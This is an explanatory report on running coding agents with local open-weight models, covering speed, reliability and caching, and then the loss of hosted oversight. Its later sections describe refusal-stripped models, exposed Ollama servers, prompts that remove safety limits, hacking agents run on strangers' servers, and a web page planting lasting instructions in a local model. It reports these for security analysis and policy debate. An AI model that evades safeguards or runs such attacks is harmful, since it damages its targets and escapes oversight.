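Users report good results but slow speeds. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, wrote in June that he had used Qwen3.6 27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks" (quoted by Willison in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*). Gerganov ran the model in an agent program stripped down to a short prompt, which fits Mori's point about long tool descriptions. Willison (2026) gives his verdict on the newer model in the title of his post, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Pedal Assist Coding also got good results from it, but some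 work on a 64 GB Mac Studio took 15 to 20 times as long as with Claude Sonnet. Turning down the reasoning doesn't always help, since Qwen warns that this can cause more failures and retries.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points. That estimate describes models like Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and is far too large for a laptop. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate of a lag of a year or less.

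The lag also depends on the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the scores in the table above may overstate how capable the open-weight models are.

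### Long tasks

Small differences in tool-call reliability add up over a long task. If each call succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never retries, the chance that all n calls succeed is pⁿ. For 50 calls, that chance is about 36% at 98% reliability per call (0.98⁵⁰) and about 95% at 99.9%.

Real agents do retry, as in the `stats.py` example. Suppose the agent detects a share d of its failed calls and tries each once more, with the same chance of success p. The reliability per step is then p + (1 − p)dp. If it detects every failure, 98% becomes 99.96%, and the chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 36% to 98%. If it detects only half of them, the chance is about 60%.

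This makes detecting mistakes very valuable. Coding suits agents so well partly because tests and error messages expose many mistakes. A wrong but valid argument, such as a meeting length of 180 minutes, raises no error. The formula also overestimates how often second attempts succeed, because a model that has misunderstood the task will often repeat its mistake.

Long tasks are also slow because each request contains the entire conversation. Without some shortcut, the model would have to process the same text again at every step. If an agent starts with 11,000 tokens of tool descriptions and adds 1,000 tokens per step, its fiftieth prompt has 60,000 tokens, close to the recommended window, and the 50 prompts total 1.775 million. A computer that processes 500 prompt tokens per second would need almost an hour to read them.

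Prefix caching avoids most of this work. The software keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the software processes only the new part. In the example, that leaves 60,000 tokens, which take two minutes to process. Lumer (2026) found that caching on hosted models cut costs by 45–80% and the wait for the first token by 13–31%. Willison (2026) quotes a statement that Claude Code's developers build the whole program around prefix caching and treat a low cache hit rate as an incident.

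The cache helps only up to the first difference between two prompts. If an agent puts the current time at the top, everything after it needs processing again, so text that changes between prompts belongs as close to the end as possible. Reusing the cache is harder when a coding agent starts side tasks, because the conversation splits into branches. Ollama 0.19 reworked its cache to reuse text across conversations, which should save memory and time in such cases, according to Product Hunt.

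Ollama caches prefixes automatically, but only while the model stays in memory. By default, it unloads a model after five minutes without a request, as Leanpub's *Prompt Caching* explains. If an agent waits ten minutes for someone to approve a command, Ollama therefore has to reload the model and reprocess the whole conversation, unless the user has raised the limit with `keep_alive`.

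## Evidence and arguments about agents that no provider oversees

Anthropic screens requests to its Claude models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can close the accounts responsible, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If a coding agent runs on a downloaded model instead, no company sees its requests. Some safeguards may still apply, depending on where they are implemented.

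Some safeguards are in the weights, the model's parameters. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that training. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it complies and then share the altered copy, so most users who want one don't have to make it themselves. The refusals may also be weak to begin with. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that refusals barely hindered the institute's tests of open-weight models' hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation of another open-weight model found the same.

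The agent program has its own safeguards, such as asking for permission before it runs a command. These work the same way with a local model, as long as the user leaves them on.

A hosting service can monitor use, set usage limits, ban accounts, and fix or withdraw a model. These are the only safeguards that necessarily disappear when a model runs locally. Monitoring and bans mostly protect other people from the user, while permission prompts protect the user from the model's mistakes. Where the model runs therefore probably matters little if an agent deletes the wrong folder, but it could matter a lot if the user is planning a break-in.

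Ollama's cloud has some hosted safeguards, but it isn't clear how much they cover. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow only lawful use, ban "harmful, offensive, or illegal content" and let the company suspend accounts. The terms cover the software as well as the cloud, so they also apply to local use. In practice Ollama couldn't enforce them there because, as its *Privacy Policy* (2026) says, it has no access to what people process locally.

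Ollama says it doesn't store prompts or replies from its cloud, but it collects some metadata, such as request counts, and says it may use personal information to detect fraud or abuse. Neither document mentions or rules out scanning prompts for misuse. Without stored prompts, Ollama would find it hard to work out later what an account had been doing.

People can also run their own filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that check messages and replies against a policy the user writes. A school could use one to check pupils' questions to a homework assistant and its answers. The models have run on Ollama since their release, according to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The smaller one is the same size as the smaller gpt-oss model, so few home computers could hold both it and a good coding model in memory.

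Whoever runs the filter can switch it off, but in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still consider such filters useful against accidental misuse and unsophisticated attackers. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

### Exposed servers

Most of the evidence on unsupervised use of Ollama comes from servers that their owners opened to the internet. The largest study is *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries.

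Most of these servers were visible only briefly, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. The number exposed at any one time was therefore probably far below 175,108. The total may also include some machines several times, because home internet connections often change address.

Over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS takes this to mean that they can execute code and reach external systems, and rates tool calling combined with missing passwords as the most severe risk in the study. The "tools" label mostly reflects the model's template, so it doesn't show that a server can execute code or reach external systems. A stranger who sends a list of tools to an exposed server gets back a proposed call, which the stranger's own program has to execute.

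The server's owner risks losing files or data this way only if strangers can also reach an agent program or document search connected to the model. SentinelLABS saw combinations of models that suggest document search, but it doesn't say how many it saw or report any stolen files. The 48% is better read as the share of servers with a model that strangers could use for their own agents.

At least 201 servers had standard prompts that remove safety limits. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the scans could only find prompts that the servers revealed. An owner who has downloaded a model with its refusals removed doesn't need such a prompt.

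Exposed servers aren't typical Ollama installations either, since the owner has to change a setting to let other machines connect. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains that once a server is open, anyone can use, copy or add models. It reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of 7,675 exposed Ollama servers, or 55%. The scan found far fewer exposed servers than the SentinelLABS study, but it covered only a single day.

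Many of those outsiders may have been cataloguing servers rather than using them. On 3,091 servers, Rapid7 found model names that look like markers, some of which contained the server's own address. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes similar behaviour. Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy servers online that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers, and only about 680 addresses (6%) ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

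### Hacking tools on other people's servers

A few of the people who use exposed servers connect them to hacking tools. On 19 and 20 March 2026, Zenity Labs' decoys recorded three apparently separate operators. Two used Ollama, and the third used LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to various models.

One of the Ollama users aimed an automated attack tool at a real French auction site, and Zenity blocked the attempt. The other sent descriptions of 150 security tools but named no target. The descriptions arrived with the request, so the tools themselves were on the operator's side, not on the exposed server. The LiteLLM user connected a Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals, but sent it only test messages.

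*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a more elaborate case from the security company Sysdig. On 12 June 2026, someone used an exposed Ollama server for about eight and a half hours to supply the model for a hacking tool. The tool was built to find weaknesses in a target and break in, with the model making the decisions at each stage. It gained new stages during the day and reappeared with all of them two days later, so its developer was probably still working on it.

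The tool requested seven models from the server. Three were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, which suggests that the operator had switched from paid services to a free server. Another was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the operator had set up. Sysdig calls the intent unclear and says the tool could have a legitimate use, although using someone else's server without permission is illegal in any case.

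These cases are good evidence that people have built such agents and run them on open-weight models. They are much weaker evidence of harm, since they involve four operators, one real target and no known successful break-in. The companies reporting them also sell security products, so they have a reason to overstate the threat.

Zenity and Sysdig could study the tools only because the operators used servers that the companies could observe. An agent sends its full instructions and history with every request, so whoever runs the server can read them. If the operators had used their own computers, a victim might have noticed an attack but would have had no record of the model's part in it. Nobody knows how often operators run such agents on their own computers. The number of cases on exposed servers can't be used to estimate this, because people with good hardware have little reason to use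 a stranger's.

### The dispute over open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the main concerns about open-weight models. People can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models, use them where nobody monitors them, and keep copies even if the developer withdraws them. This makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

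Defenders of open weights can reply that criminals misuse hosted models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign run through Claude. Zenity describes it as the first AI-orchestrated campaign caught in the wild. Hosted safeguards didn't stop the attackers from using Claude, but Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers.

The risk from losing hosted safeguards also depends on what the models can do. In AISI's tests, published in July 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks should be harder to attack. AISI sees this lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without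 hosted safeguards.

GLM-5.2 is far too big to run on a laptop. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers. That group excludes most people but includes governments and organised criminals. The protection that model size provides will also be temporary if smaller models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026.

Another reply is that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to the risk from existing models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applied this test to Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company's two open-weight models. The company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did no better than comparable open-weight models, so Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the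 weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a reasonable test for a single release, but each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point without numbers. Comparing new models with existing open-weight ones also doesn't show how much risk the new models add beyond hosted models, which matters most here.

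The two sides disagree sharply about Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In a September report, Anthropic called the model a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Each company has a commercial interest in its position. Staged release gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't restrict anyone once the weights are public.

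The case for local models rests on their benefits as well as on doubts about the risk. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) gives the founders' reasons: users own their models, pay no fee per token and can keep their data on their own machines. AISI adds that a provider can't change or discontinue a model that someone has already downloaded. Privacy alone may be reason enough for a hospital or a law firm to choose a local model. Hosted monitoring conflicts with this benefit because a provider has to process prompts to check them for misuse.

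But these benefits don't require publishing the weights of the most capable models. A small model that summarises medical records on a local computer offers the same privacy as a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. The main disagreement is therefore about the most capable models, where a better coding agent is usually also a better hacking tool.

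Defenders of open models often argue that they distribute power. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Thinking Machines also argues that outsiders can inspect and revise what developers build into an open-weight model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because it would otherwise leave the field to China.

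Open weights reduce but don't end dependence on a few companies. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common model families on the servers in the SentinelLABS study, and each comes from a very large company. Users can keep and modify the versions they have but still rely on those companies for better ones.

Some people think the dispute is a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the most urgent danger is AI that improves itself beyond human control. danielms thinks today's open-weight models aren't capable enough for that, and that governments should stop frontier development instead of banning open weights. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Even if both are right,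 the concern about hacking remains, because hacking needs only a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it.

### Possible remedies

The easiest problem to fix is the lack of authentication. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had an authentication gate. Ollama could require a key whenever someone opens the server to other machines. Programs like Claude Code would need only a small change, since they already send a placeholder key. Requiring a key would keep most strangers off exposed servers, including operators like those in the Zenity and Sysdig cases, but it would not stop people from misusing models on their own machines.

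Safer agent programs would mostly help honest users, since an attacker can turn off permission prompts or write a program without them, as the developer in Sysdig's case did. Agent programs can also create new security holes. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows setup of NVIDIA's agent program that left Ollama's interface open without a password. A malicious web page could have used that interface to plant lasting instructions in the local model.

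Governments could also place duties on the people who run the models. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this. According to Tse and colleagues, it makes someone who modifies a general-purpose model its "provider" if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name. The rule doesn't apply to people who download a model and run it unchanged, whatever tools they connect to it. Laws against hacking do apply to them, but only help if the police can find them.

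Broader duties would work best for businesses, which regulators can identify and inspect. On home networks, it is often unclear who is responsible for a server or who could shut it down. SentinelLABS couldn't assign 16–19% of the servers it found to a type of network. Intervening at the sites that distribute models may be more practical. These sites can remove versions altered for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people can find copies elsewhere. Ollama could also remove these versions, since it runs its own model library.

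Of these remedies, only testing before release can affect what a determined attacker does on a private machine, because it can lead a developer to change the weights or withhold them. The tests have to cover what the model can do once its refusals are removed, as Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for this kind of worst-case testing, along with tools to trace harmful models already circulating.

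If a model fails, the developer can try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, since retraining can't simply reactivate knowledge the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. Filtering suits agents less well, because an agent with web search can look things up, and Tse and colleagues point out that a model can still use dangerous information it gets from a tool. Filtering is probably also harder for hacking than for biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. The remaining option is to withhold the weights, which depends on each developer's willingness and can't affect models that people have already downloaded.
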